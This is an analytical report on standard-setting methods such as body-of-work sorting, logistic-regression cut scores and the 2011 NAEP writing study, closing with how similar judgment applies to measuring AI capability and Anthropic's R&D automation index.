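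Taking three tests from each folder guards against chance agreement. Suppose a test sits exactly on the borderline, and each of 16 panelists independently has an even chance of choosing either level. At least 11 would choose the same level about one time in five, but they would rarely do so on all three tests. The panel may also find no doubtful folder, because a cut score can fall in the gap between two folders. Range-finding has then already placed the cut score between two neighbouring scores, and further reading would add little.

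### Pinpointing

For pinpointing, the panelists divide into as many groups as there are cut scores, and the organisers pass the chosen folders round until everyone has read them all. Panelists now choose between two levels instead of four. In folder 2 they decided whether each test was Advanced or Proficient, and they could write a comment if neither seemed right. With 16 panelists and five tests at each score, there should be 80 judgments per score.

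| Total score | Advanced | Proficient | Share Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| 45 | 58 | 22 | 72.5% |
| 44 | 46 | 34 | 57.5% |
| 43 | 29 | 34 | 36% of 80, or 46% of 63 |

The last row adds up to 63, so either a figure is wrong or 17 judgments are missing. The 34 also appears in the row above, so it may be a copying error for 51.

In range-finding, the single test with 46 points received 10 of 16 votes for Advanced, but here the five tests with that score received 72 of 80. If the first test got 10 votes again, the other four averaged 15.5. Either the panelists had changed their minds or one test was a poor guide to the others with the same score, and both possibilities are reasons to read the whole folder.

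### Turning the judgments into a cut score

Kingston and colleagues define the cut score as the total at which a panelist is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring levels. In the table this point lies between 43 and 44. To find it more precisely, the organisers use logistic regression, a standard way of relating a yes-or-no outcome to a number. The equation is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × score

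Here p is the probability that a panelist rates a test with that score as Advanced, ln is the natural logarithm, a is the intercept and b is the slope. Radwan and Rogers swap the names of a and b but use the same equation.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. At 46 points the odds of Advanced are 72 to 8, or 9 to 1, and the logarithm of 9 is 2.20. The log odds are 0.97 at 45 points and 0.30 at 44. A straight line through the percentages would eventually go above 100% or below zero. Log odds have no limits, and converting a straight line through them back to percentages gives an S-shaped curve.

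At the cut score p is 0.5, so the odds are even and their logarithm is zero. Setting a + b × score to zero and solving for the score gives:

cut score = −a / b

If the row for 43 points should read 29 and 51, the best fit to the four rows has a = −37.74 and b = 0.864. The cut score is 37.74 divided by 0.864, or about 43.7. Each extra point multiplies the odds of Advanced by about 2.4. The fitted curve gives Advanced shares of 88%, 76%, 57% and 36%, close to the actual shares. If the row is correct as printed and only 63 judgments exist, the same calculation gives 43.4.

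The published cut score is 42.7. Radwan and Rogers don't explain the difference, and rounding doesn't account for it. A cut score of 42.7 implies that a panelist would call a 43-point test Advanced more often than not, but most judgments in that row were not Advanced. The range-finding votes don't explain the difference either. In folder 2, 62.5% of the votes were for Advanced at 46 points and 37.5% at 43, which would put the even point at about 44.5.

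If the 34 is correct and the 29 is a misprint for 46, the fit gives 42.9, close to the published 42.7, but the panel would then have voted identically at 43 and 44 points. Alternatively, the published figure may come from a larger set of judgments. Radwan and Rogers describe it as lying between 38 and 44, which is not the score range of folder 2. The discrepancy changes the result for pupils with exactly 43 points, who are Advanced under the published cut score and Proficient under a fit of 43.4 or 43.7.

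Rounding can matter as much. Massachusetts gives no half points, so a pupil needs 43 to reach a cut score of 42.7. Radwan and Rogers give an example cut score of 20.5 between Below Basic and Basic, and say it should be rounded down to 20. Panelists are slightly more likely to put a 20-point test in Below Basic than in Basic, so rounding down favours the pupil. The half-point change is about the size of the larger of the method's two standard errors.

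### Two standard errors

To find out how much the cut score depends on the panelists, the organisers fit the curve separately to each person's judgments, so a panel of 16 produces 16 cut scores. The standard error across panelists is the standard deviation of those scores divided by the square root of 16. For the Massachusetts test, the standard error was about half a point, so the individual cut scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points.

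The organisers can also calculate a standard error from a single fit to everyone's judgments. The fit supplies standard errors for the intercept and the slope, σa and σb, and the correlation between the two estimates, ρ. The variance of the cut score is then approximately:

var(−a/b) ≈ σa²/b² + a²σb²/b⁴ − 2aρσaσb/b³

The square root of this is the standard error. The formula comes from a Taylor expansion, which treats −a/b as linear for small errors in a and b. Radwan and Rogers mistakenly print σb without its square in the middle term. In the fit with a cut score of 43.7, σa is 5.54, σb is 0.125 and ρ is −0.9997. The corrected formula gives a standard error of 0.17 points on the 50-point test, while the printed one gives about 17 points. The published pooled standard errors for this test lie between 0.13 and 0.19.

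Anyone who does this calculation by hand needs to keep many decimal places, because the first two terms come to about 41 and 40, and the third cancels almost all of their sum. The third term is this large because ρ is almost −1. The intercept is the line's value at a score of zero, far from the scores of 43 to 46 that panelists judged, so a slightly steeper line needs a much lower intercept, which makes the correlation strongly negative.

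The pooled standard error is only about a third of the one across panelists because the single fit treats all the judgments as independent. Folder 2 should have produced 320 judgments, but they came from 16 panelists who each read 20 tests, and a strict panelist is likely to be strict about most tests. If each panelist read another 20 tests, the pooled standard error would fall by about 30%, although the cut score would depend just as much on who was on the panel. The standard error across panelists is about three times as large as the pooled one, so the variance is about nine times as large, and the 320 judgments carry about as much information as 36 independent ones.

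Radwan and Rogers say it is unclear which standard error to use, and suggest that the choice may not matter because both tend to be below one point. The standard error across panelists is the better guide to whether a similar panel would set the same cut score. But, as in paper selection, it doesn't account for the choice of tests, because all 16 panelists read the same ones. A small standard error shows only that similar panelists drew the line in similar places, though Radwan and Rogers also take it as a sign that the cut score is close to the true one.

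### Dropping the second sorting

Pinpointing takes an extra day, and someone has to find and copy 200 tests for its folders before the organisers know which folders the panel will need. The developers therefore calculated cut scores from the range-finding votes alone and compared them with the cut scores after pinpointing. The differences were 0.1 points for Advanced, 0.3 for Proficient and 0.0 for Basic, all smaller than the half-point standard error across panelists.

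The later version drops pinpointing. To make up for this, the range-finding folder holds two or three tests at every score from the guessing level up, and panelists sort them twice with a discussion in between. On a test with 40 usable scores, each panelist reads 80 to 120 tests instead of 30. Radwan and Rogers think this is too many and suggest trying every other score first.

The comparison gives limited support for dropping the second sorting. Radwan and Rogers report only one set of three differences, and the same panelists made both sets of judgments, so a shared misreading of the level descriptions would affect both. The comparison also used the old range-finding folder, but the new one has more tests and should do better.

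Stronger evidence came from the 2011 NAEP writing assessment for grades 8 and 12. Measured Progress, a testing company that describes body of work as its flagship method, ran the standard-setting exercise. Luz Bay, who co-wrote the 2001 chapter, led it. The company published a process report (Bay, Clough and colleagues, 2012) and a technical report (Bay, Dunn and colleagues, 2012), both titled *Developing Achievement Levels on the 2011 National Assessment of Educational Progress*.

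The company had planned two rounds of range-finding and one of pinpointing, and tested this plan with 36 panelists in November 2011. In the pinpointing round, panelists judged 15 samples for each cut score, spread evenly from below the lowest panelist's cut score to above the highest. The resulting cut scores were very unstable. This isn't surprising, because the company calculated each panelist's cut score from only 15 judgments, nearly all of borderline work. When a panelist's judgments barely track the scores, the slope b is close to zero, and the cut score, −a/b, can land almost anywhere. Massachusetts, by contrast, had pooled 16 people's judgments of 20 tests.

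The company's technical advisers considered using all 45 pinpointing samples for every cut score. But a panelist who had called a sample "below Proficient" might have meant Basic or something lower, so that judgment couldn't help find the Basic cut score. They also considered adding the pinpointing judgments to those from the second round, but that would have tied panelists to their earlier opinions even if their reading of the level descriptions had since changed. The advisers instead recommended a third range-finding round with new samples. The method's designers abandoned pinpointing here because it reduced precision, which it was meant to increase.

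### The 2011 NAEP writing study

The pilot had also led the company to rewrite the level descriptions, which it tested on a small group in January 2012. The final meeting was held in St. Louis that February and lasted four days. It had 27 panelists for grade 8 and 28 for grade 12, and just over half were teachers. The organisers divided each panel into two similar groups to compare their cut scores.

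Each pupil had written two pieces, which together formed a body of work, and raters had scored each piece from 1 to 6. Each grade had 22 writing tasks, combined in pairs to make 44 test forms. The organisers used 11 forms that covered all the tasks. Each of the two groups of panelists read work from seven of these forms, including three that both groups read, so nobody had to learn all 22 tasks.

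NAEP doesn't give scores to individual pupils, but setting a cut score requires placing the samples on a scale, so the company calculated a score for each one. It started with the average ability expected of a pupil with those two marks, given the difficulty of the tasks and the spread of ability among pupils in general. This number, called an expected a posteriori estimate, is on a scale centred on zero. Multiplying it by 35.34 and adding 150.02 converts it to the NAEP scale for grade 8, so an estimate of 0.65 becomes 173. Before showing scores to the panelists, the company added 99 points to every grade 8 score and 416 to every grade 12 score, to keep the results secret and discourage comparisons between grades.

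Panelists did all their sorting on screen, in software the company had written for the purpose. They opened a sample from a list, read each task and the pupil's response, typed notes and chose a level from a menu. In an early trial, 50 samples took up to three hours. The company estimated that a paper version would have needed 12,000 to 24,000 sheets. The software also calculated cut scores within a minute of the last panelist's final choice, so the panel didn't have to wait hours for them. The list ran from the highest-scoring sample to the lowest. According to Bay and colleagues, the method hides the scores themselves so they don't influence the panel, although Radwan and Rogers describe folders in which the mark for each question appears beside the answer.

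The training resembled that in Massachusetts. Panelists took the test on the same kind of laptop that pupils had used, marked their own writing, and sorted 18 single responses into levels before practising on six complete samples. After this they sorted work in three rounds:

- In round 1 they sorted 50 samples, spread evenly over the score range. They then saw the cut scores, a chart of where each panelist had placed them (under secret codes) and a tally of votes for every sample. The grade panel discussed about eight samples. The organisers favoured samples that panelists had placed in the most levels, those with the widest spread of votes, even splits, and samples whose most common level was out of line with that of their neighbours on the list.
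- In round 2 they sorted the same 50 again and could change any of their choices. The organisers then showed them what share of pupils would reach each level. A slider on the screen let panelists move a cut score and watch the shares change.
- In round 3 they sorted 50 new samples, and the cut scores from this round were the panel's recommendation.

Between rounds, the organisers told panelists how they could move a cut score. To raise the Proficient cut score, for example, they could move some samples from Proficient down to Basic. The organisers added that the choices must ultimately match the level descriptions. Even so, a panelist could use this advice to choose a cut score first and then sort the samples to produce it.

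After each round, the software fitted three curves to each panelist's judgments, for Basic or above, Proficient or above, and Advanced. Each curve gave a cut score of −a/b, and the panel's cut score for each level was the median of its members' cut scores. The company chose the median so that one very strict or lenient panelist couldn't pull the result far. In grade 8, for example, one panelist's Basic cut score was 27 points below the panel's.

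Fitting a separate curve for each panelist only works if that panelist has judged samples to be on both sides of every cut score. In the first field trial, the organisers left out pupils with top marks on both pieces because they thought such work would obviously be Advanced. Some panelists then judged nothing Advanced, and the software couldn't calculate a cut score for them. Later rounds included the top scorers. A perfectly consistent panelist, who calls every sample above a certain score Advanced and none below it, also causes a problem. A steeper curve always fits those judgments better, so the slope has no finite value, and any cut score between the two groups of samples fits equally well.

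Bay and colleagues justify the 0.5 probability by arguing that a panelist choosing at random would produce it, so anything higher shows intention. This doesn't work for all three cut scores, because a panelist who picked one of the four levels at random would choose Advanced a quarter of the time and Basic or above three quarters of the time. The 0.5 makes more sense as Kingston and colleagues treat it, as the point where a panelist is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring levels.

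The table shows the panel's cut scores on the NAEP scale, with the share of pupils who reached each of the final ones.

| Grade and level | Round 2 | Round 3 (final) | Pupils at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 8 Basic | 120 | 120 | 80% |
| Grade 8 Proficient | 174 | 173 | 27% |
| Grade 8 Advanced | 220 | 211 | 3% |
| Grade 12 Basic | 122 | 122 | 79% |
| Grade 12 Proficient | 167 | 173 | 27% |
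| Grade 12 Advanced | 213 | 210 | 3% |

The largest change was at Advanced in grade 8, where the cut score fell by 9 points and the share of pupils above it rose from 1.3% to 3.0%. The panelists had just seen how few pupils would be Advanced, and they were also reading new samples, so we can't tell which of these lowered the cut score.

Right after the meeting, some of the panelists used the new level descriptions to sort 50 samples from NAEP's 2007 writing assessment. For the grade 8 samples that the old cut scores put in Basic, 58% of the panelists' judgments were Basic, 34% were Below Basic and 8% were Proficient. When the company calculated cut scores from the same judgments and classified the samples by score, 83% of those grade 8 samples were Basic. A cut score sorts work by its score alone, so the result doesn't show the panelists' disagreements about individual samples.

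### One model for all the judgments

The median of separate fits avoids the main mistake of pooling, which is to treat one panelist's judgments as if they came from many people. But it also treats the panelists as if they had read unrelated samples, when the members of a group had all read the same ones. After the meeting, the company's technical advisers recommended that it look into a generalized linear mixed model, which Bay and colleagues call appropriate for these data.

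A simple model of this kind extends the earlier equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × score + u + v

Each panelist's u is positive if they are lenient and negative if they are strict. Each sample's v is positive if panelists like it more than its score would suggest. In the model, u and v each follow a bell curve centered on zero, and fitting the model estimates how wide each curve is. The model is called "mixed" because it combines the fixed quantities a and b with these random ones, and "generalized" because it can handle outcomes such as yes-or-no choices.

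The cut score for a typical panelist and a typical sample is still −a/b. A strict panelist's is −(a + u)/b, so with the Massachusetts slope of 0.864, a u of −0.864 raises the cut score by one point. The model accounts for which judgments share a panelist or a sample, so its standard error doesn't shrink just because each person read more work. A separate fit to an erratic panelist's 15 judgments can produce an absurd cut score, while the mixed model pulls that panelist's estimate towards the rest of the group. The mixed model might therefore have made the pinpointing round usable, though the company doesn't report trying it.

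The company recalculated the six final cut scores with a mixed model. Five came out 1 to 3 points lower, and the grade 8 Advanced cut score didn't change. Bay and colleagues conclude that the two sets are very similar and always well within one standard error of each other. That conclusion is less certain because their comparison table swaps the standard errors for Basic and Advanced. With the swap corrected, the grade 12 Advanced cut score has a bootstrap standard error of 1.06, but it moved by 2 points. The bootstrap standard error measures how much the median varied across 1,000 random samples of the panelists' cut scores.

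The company also calculated standard errors with a formula for medians, which gives 6.08 for the same cut score. That figure is hard to believe, because the formula gives only 3.94 and 0.88 for the two halves of the panel, and the whole panel's median should normally be more stable than the median of either half.

Small changes on this scale can affect many pupils. The grade 12 Proficient cut score was 173, and the mixed model's estimate was 170. The panel's cut score had also been 170 after round 1, when the company calculated that 29.8% of pupils would reach it, compared with 26.8% at 173.

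## Where judges of whole work go wrong

The curve that turns panelists' choices into a cut score uses only each work sample's total score. Anything else that sways a panelist, such as an unfinished essay or a sample's place in the pile, either averages out or moves the cut score. A shift that the whole panel shares doesn't show up in the standard errors, so the organisers have to look for it in other ways.

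### Weak parts that veto strong ones

A total score is compensatory, so if raters mark two essays from 1 to 6, marks of 6 and 2 count the same as two 4s. Panelists may not judge this way. A panelist who thinks a Proficient writer never produces a 2 will place the writer with a 6 and a 2 below Proficient, despite the strong essay. Measurement specialists call this conjunctive judgment.

Suppose two panelists agree that 4 is the lowest Proficient mark. The compensatory panelist accepts any pupil who averages at least 4, so a total of 8 is Proficient, a total of 7 is not, and the cut score is 7.5. The other panelist requires at least 4 on each essay. The table shows the results if the panel reads one sample of each possible pair of marks.

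| Total | Possible pairs of marks | Pairs with at least 4 on both essays |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 |

This panelist accepts half the samples with a total score of 9, so their cut score is about 9. The two panelists have the same idea of a Proficient essay, but their cut scores are 1.5 points apart on a scale from 2 to 12.

ACT's earlier research for NAEP suggested that panelists probably did not judge whole test booklets in a compensatory way. Chen, Loomis and Fisher (2000), in *Developing Achievement Levels on the 1998 NAEP in Civics and Writing*, reported that teachers who sorted grade 8 civics booklets tended to place them at the level their scores indicated or one level lower. The same teachers tended to place their own pupils higher than the pupils' scores indicated. Studies in geography, U.S. history and science had similar results for booklets.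 A veto would explain the low placements, but so would a demanding reading of the level descriptions. In 2000, however, Luz Bay analysed the 1998 data and found signs of compensatory judgment. ACT's technical advisers had doubted in 1997 whether the distinction was real, and worried that some panelists would have strong opinions that fitted neither model.

The level descriptions may encourage panelists to veto a sample over one weakness. The 2011 description of Proficient writing in grade 8 states what purpose, structure, ideas, supporting details, voice, sentences, word choice and grammar should be like, but not whether excellent ideas can make up for poor grammar. A panelist who reads it literally will want a sample to meet every requirement.

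To tell the two kinds of judgment apart, the organisers need uneven samples with the same totals as even ones. They can then add a term to the usual equation, where "gap" is the difference between the two marks:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × total + c × gap

If c is close to zero, panelists are compensatory. If c is negative, they mark uneven work down, and if it is positive, they reward a pupil's best work. The equation gives the better essay a weight of b + c and the weaker essay a weight of b − c, so when c equals −b, only the weaker essay counts.

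Panelists can also settle on a level after reading the first essay, so that it dominates their judgment. To check for this, the organisers can replace the total with the marks for the two essays, each with its own slope. If the slope for the first essay is much steeper than the second, the panel has largely ignored the second essay. This check requires the two marks to differ often enough to tell the slopes apart.

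ACT's advisers also considered asking panelists more directly. In the "grid" method, panelists would have marked which of the 36 combinations of two marks belonged in each level. A planned study of score profiles would have shown them key combinations of uneven marks, included 20 duplicate profiles to check their consistency, and linked their answers to a questionnaire about their strategy. The advisers dropped the grid method in June 1998, after noting that it could introduce strategies that contradicted NAEP's scoring model. That reason is awkward because panelists who think one low mark should rule out a level would still think so without the grid.

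The simplest remedy is to tell panelists which rule to use. For the 1998 writing pilot, the advisers drafted an instruction that some of a pupil's work could fall below a level as long as the average was above it. They also debated showing panelists the scores, which might stop them from vetoing a pupil over one weak piece but could start arguments about the scoring. If the organisers conclude that the veto is right, they should change the scoring instead, for example by requiring a minimum mark on each part, because a cut score on the total can't enforce a veto.

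### Work that is good in parts

Uneven work is hard to place even when panelists agree on a rule. The organisers in Massachusetts left out tests with uneven scores across their parts. This makes judging simpler, but the remaining samples are less like the work that pupils produce.

Removing work with uneven marks can also hide a panelist's requirement for a minimum mark on each essay. Suppose the organisers in the example above remove every pair of marks that differ by more than one point. At a total of 7 only the pairs of 3 and 4 remain, and at a total of 8 only the pair of 4s. The panelist who wants 4 on both essays now rejects every 7 and accepts every 8, which gives a cut score of 7.5, the same as the compensatory panelist's. The panelist's standard hasn't changed, but the disagreement no longer appears in the data. Pupils with a 6 and a 2 will be Proficient, although this panelist would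 have refused them.

NAEP's advisers made similar choices on a smaller scale. According to Chen and colleagues, they suggested replacing a training booklet that had a 3 on one topic and an off-task answer on the other with one that had two 3s. For the final 1998 meeting, they recommended leaving out all booklets with an off-task answer. Panelists trained this way get no practice with the hardest cases.

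Some unevenness in a pupil's work comes from the test. In the September 2011 field trial for the NAEP writing study, Bay and colleagues had panelists take the test under its 30-minute limit for each task. Some ran out of time in the middle of a sentence, and later observations showed that the same thing had happened to some high-achieving pupils. A panelist who reads a strong first essay and an unfinished second one has to guess whether the pupil lacked skill or time, and the level descriptions don't help.

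It is a sign of trouble when panelists disagree more about uneven samples than about even ones with the same total. Including uneven samples about as often as they occur among pupils, and calculating the cut score with and without them, is better than removing them. If the two results are close, the organisers need not worry. If they aren't, the board that adopts the cut score should be told, because it is also deciding how much a bad part matters. Including uneven samples makes the judgments noisier, so the panel will have to read more samples. Whether to include them matters at least as much for AI agents, whose work may combine an excellent part with a broken one.

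### When the pile is in order

In July 1998 ACT tried "booklet classification", in which panelists sort pupils' whole test booklets into levels. Loomis and colleagues describe 40 panelists in four groups of ten. Two groups sorted booklets. The other two estimated borderline pupils' average marks on each topic, and finally chose a point for each level on a chart of expected marks.

Each panelist in groups A and B sorted 40 booklets, 20 from each of two test forms, into seven categories: Below Basic, the three levels, and a borderline category for each level. Panelists shared ten booklets with the neighbour on each side, so that they could discuss them before sorting again. They knew that the booklets were ordered from lowest score to highest, but the organisers told them that this was only one of many possible orders and that they didn't have to follow it.

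The table shows the cut scores after each group's last round of judging, before panelists recommended changes. On this scale, pupils average 155 with a standard deviation of 14. Brackets show the share of pupils at or above each cut score.

| Group and method | Basic | Proficient | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sorting booklets | 131.6 (94.9%) | 156.8 (44.8%) | 196.5 (0.1%) |
| B, sorting booklets | 131.5 (94.9%) | 154.3 (52.3%) | 190.0 (0.4%) |
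| C, rating topics | 136.2 (90.7%) | 171.5 (11.9%) | 208.6 (0.0%) |
| D, rating topics | 122.6 (98.8%) | 165.7 (22.3%) | 215.7 (0.0%) |

Earlier studies had generally found that sorting booklets gave higher cut scores at every level than rating items, but here the Advanced cut score was 12 to 26 points lower. Loomis and colleagues suggest that this was because the booklets were ordered by score. Panelists knew that the last booklets had the highest scores, which may have made it easier to call them Advanced. In earlier studies, where the booklets were unordered, panelists often put every booklet below Advanced.

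This explanation is plausible, but the trial couldn't test it because no group sorted unordered booklets. The cut scores set by groups A and B are also low only compared with those set by the other two groups. Fewer than 1 pupil in 200 reached Advanced under the cut scores from A and B, and practically nobody did under the others.

ACT charted the panelists' choices and found that they didn't simply follow the order, because they had put some booklets in a higher level than others with similar or better scores. Still, an ordered pile gives panelists information about the scores. If they use it, their judgments will track the scores more closely, so the curve will be steeper and the standard error smaller, even if they are no better at reading essays.

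Groups A and B agreed closely, which favors sorting whole work, but the order of the pile may also have helped them agree. In the first round, before any group had seen results, their cut scores were 1.6 points apart at Basic and 3.5 at Proficient. Groups C and D, who also had identical instructions at that stage, set cut scores 15.4 and 14.8 points apart.

The organisers of the 2011 writing study planned to show samples from lowest to highest in the field trial. Panelists had strong opinions afterwards about whether to use score order at all, and the final meeting went from highest to lowest. A descending list could lead panelists to guess that the last samples must be Below Basic. Organisers can measure the effect of order by giving similar groups the same samples in ascending, descending and random order and comparing the cut scores. If this is too expensive, random order is safer, although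 panelists will take longer.

### ACT's reasons for rejecting the method

After the trial, ACT gave four reasons for not using booklet classification:

- It had no reliable way to calculate the cut scores.
- Its earlier research had consistently found higher cut scores than with item ratings.
- Panelists were probably using a non-compensatory model.
- The logistics were immense.

The most serious problem was how to calculate the cut scores. One method merged each borderline category with its level and found the score that best separated neighbouring levels. Another averaged the scores of the borderline booklets alone. The two methods gave very different cut scores, although Loomis and colleagues say they should in theory have been essentially equivalent. ACT also tried a weighted average of the two, and a cubic curve relating the seven categories to the scores. Its advisers considered the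 merged categories and the cubic curve unsound.

The score that best separates two levels can differ from the average score of the borderline work, even when a panelist is perfectly consistent. Suppose a panelist puts booklets with scores of 130, 135, 140, 145 and 150 in Basic, those with 155, 160 and 165 in Borderline Proficient, and those with 170 and 175 in Proficient. The score that best separates Basic from the rest lies between 150 and 155, say 152.5, but the borderline booklets average 160. If pupils' scores follow a bell curve, 57% of them reach the lower cut score and 36% reach the higher one. The weighted average is 154.2, because it counts all ten booklets once and the three borderline ones again. The results differ because panelists use "borderline" for a band of work inside the level, and the middle of that band is higher than its lower edge.

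Logistic regression avoids this problem, since panelists only choose a level and the calculation finds the boundary. By 2011 NAEP was using it, with software that also removed most of the paperwork. The objection that cut scores were too high was always weak, because a higher cut score is a fault only if the lower one is right, and the trial didn't produce higher ones. The objection that a veto is possible has lasted, since a better formula doesn't answer it.

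The trial also showed that sorting real work can confuse panelists about percentages. Some in groups A and B had put more than 1% of their booklets, each written by a real pupil, in Advanced or its borderline category, and couldn't see why hardly any pupils reached that level. The organisers had spread the booklets evenly over the score range, so the pile contained far more excellent work than a typical group of pupils would produce. They explained this several times, but panelists still found it hard to reconcile the percentages with their own sorting. The misunderstanding matters if panelists then lower a cut score to make the percentages match their pile.

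### Descriptions that mean different things

Panelists can disagree about which samples are better or about where a level starts, and the two look different in the data. If panelists disagree about quality, their individual curves are shallow. If they read the level descriptions differently, each curve is steep but the curves are shifted apart. A whole panel can also read the descriptions differently from an earlier panel, which shows up only when the panels are compared.

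This last problem arose in the 2011 NAEP writing study. Another contractor had written the level descriptions, and the governing board approved them provisionally in August 2011. After the November pilot, the same panelists used the descriptions to sort work from the 2007 writing test, whose levels dated from 1998. According to Bay and colleagues, the results showed apparently large changes in how panelists understood the levels.

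The comparison was imperfect because pupils had written the 2007 test by hand and the 2011 test on computers, and the topics and scoring guides had also changed. In the debriefings, panelists also commented on the descriptions, and the technical advisers recommended revising them. Two content specialists worked with the board's staff to bring the descriptions closer to the board's general definitions of the levels. They made the wording more parallel between grades and between levels, using a matrix that set out each feature of writing level by level. The board's standards committee strongly recommended trying any new version with panelists first. The company did so in a one-day trial on January 27, 2012, made minor changes after the debriefing, and used the revised descriptions at the final meeting eleven days later.

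Even the final version relies on fine differences in wording. In grade 8, a Basic writer develops "many" ideas effectively and a Proficient writer develops "most" of them. In grade 12, the Basic description uses "most". The grade 8 rule about errors is easier to apply, because errors may impede meaning at Basic but not at Proficient. Panelists learn what "many" and "most" mean by discussing real samples, so a new panel with different samples could interpret the words differently.

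The level descriptions can also emphasize different qualities from the scoring guides. NAEP's advisers noted in 1998 that the scoring guides for writing concentrated on measurable qualities and the level descriptions on more qualitative ones. Such a mismatch tends to make panelists' curves shallow, even when they understand the descriptions well. Rewriting the descriptions to match the scoring guides would fix this, but it could remove the qualities the board cared about.

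Testing revised descriptions on a new panel is the right remedy, as long as the organisers record why they made each change. Otherwise they could keep rewriting them until the cut scores look acceptable.

### Equal scores in different levels, and gaps between scores

Panelists regularly place two samples with the same score at different levels. If nearly all of them prefer the same sample, they probably see something that the score misses, and the organisers should have raters score both samples again. If panelists split in different directions, the cause is more likely their own inconsistency, which discussion and practice can reduce.

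Equal marks may also represent unequal achievements. ACT's advisers wanted panelists to understand that a 3 could be worth 2.8 on an easy topic and 3.4 on a hard one. Two essays, each marked from 1 to 6, have 11 possible totals but 36 possible combinations of marks. NAEP estimates ability from each combination and the difficulty of its topics, which separates samples with the same total.

Where pupils' scores bunch together, there may be no work to read near the cut score, and the fitted curve places the boundary in a gap between scores. This is harmless while the same test is in use, because every point within the gap divides the pupils in the same way. But if the cut score is then applied to another form of the test, and some pupils score inside the gap, the exact position of the cut score decides their levels.

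Adam Wyse and colleagues proposed construct maps to fix both problems. A construct map is a drawing of the score scale with typical performances marked on it. Panelists can see where each sample lies, what work is typical above and below it, and where there are gaps with no samples. A panelist who has put two samples with equal scores in different levels can see the conflict and reconsider. Panelists can also choose where in a gap to place a cut score by asking whether work slightly better than the last sample below the gap would meet the description.

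The chart that groups C and D used in 1998 gives some indirect evidence about letting panelists choose a point on a visible scale. Each row was a scale score, each column was a topic, and each cell held the average mark expected from pupils with that score. In the last round, panelists chose one row for each level. In group C, the standard deviation of individual cut scores fell from 20.2 to 11.4 at Basic and from 16.9 to 11.6 at Proficient. In group D, it barely changed at Basic and fell from 15.3 to 11.7 at Proficient. At Advanced, it rose from 16.1 to 17.9 in group C and from 11.3 to 14.9 in group D. The chart therefore brought panelists closer together in the middle of the scale, where they had plenty of pupils' work to think of, but not at the top. These panelists were rating topics, so panelists who sort whole samples might respond differently.

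A visible scale can also lead panelists to choose a number and forget the description. For this reason, ACT replaced the scale scores on the first version of the chart with letters. Of the 20 panelists who used it, 5 said it had influenced their final choices "greatly", 6 to a modest degree, and 9 somewhere in between.

Such displays also have to be simple. The company that ran the 2011 study planned a graphical version of the chart but left it out because the curves for the different writing tasks were so similar. In the field trial, the company showed panelists the share of pupils who earned each mark on each task, and the panelists found this too confusing to use.

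## Judgment of whole outputs in AI capability determinations today

AI developers and public institutes already judge whole stretches of agent work. Their staff, or AI models working for them, read the record of what an agent did and decide what it shows about the system. These exercises look little like a school panel, but the same questions apply. A good technical report on a cut score gives the level descriptions, the number and backgrounds of the panelists, how the organisers combined the judgments, and how much the panelists differed. The company that ran the 2011 NAEP writing study reported all of this. With AI systems, it also matters whether the judges were independent of the developer and whether they knew which system they were judging.

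### Why developers look beyond test scores

Tests of AI systems quickly become too easy. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's task set could measure. When every strong system scores close to the maximum, a cut score near the top can't separate them.

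Anthropic also argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect real automation, and they propose other metrics, such as capital's share of spending on AI research.

Models with high scores can also fail to produce good work. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test of six models on real tasks from the research group's own work. None met Epoch's "employee standard", including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. That standard is a performance level for whole pieces of work, so the test was itself a small capability determination. The weight it deserves depends on who applied the standard and whether a second reader would have agreed.

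Developers write capability thresholds in prose. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must add safeguards, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. No test item corresponds to that phrase, so someone has to judge whether the evidence as a whole fits it.

These are good reasons for judging the whole, but not for judging it informally. When a panelist sorts 50 samples, the organisers can see which ones the other panelists placed differently. But if a risk team weighs benchmark scores, staff opinions and its own experience and then announces a conclusion, outsiders can't see which piece of evidence decided it, and a second team couldn't repeat the procedure because nobody has written it down.

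### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. To measure the first, Anthropic built a prototype "R&D Automation Index" on a scale that Epoch AI developed. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement.

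The two levels that matter most now are AL3 and AL4. At AL3, Claude does "large chunks of work under close human direction", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. At AL4, or "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. To reach AL5, it would have to find a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person.

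Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so roughly two thirds must have been at AL3. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

An outside organisation wrote the scale, so Anthropic didn't draft the levels to fit its own results. But the boundary between AL3 and AL4 depends on the difference between "large chunks" and "most" of a task, and between close direction and supervision. NAEP's grade 8 writing descriptions make a similarly fine distinction between "many" and "most". An agent that does nearly all of a task while a researcher corrects it every few minutes fits part of each description. If a more lenient reading moved one in ten of the AL3 tasks up a level, and all tasks counted equally, the 26% would rise to about 32%.

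The levels also describe who did the work, but not how hard it was or how well it turned out. A company could raise its AL4 share by giving its model more of its routine tasks, even if the model had not improved. The index therefore measures both how Anthropic uses Claude and what Claude can do, but a capability determination should consider only what Claude can do.

The raters were Anthropic's own models, which worked from Slack messages and other internal records, whereas the Massachusetts panelists read the pupils' tests. Because the models' evidence includes what colleagues wrote about a piece of work, a task that staff discussed at length may look different from one that an agent finished with little discussion.

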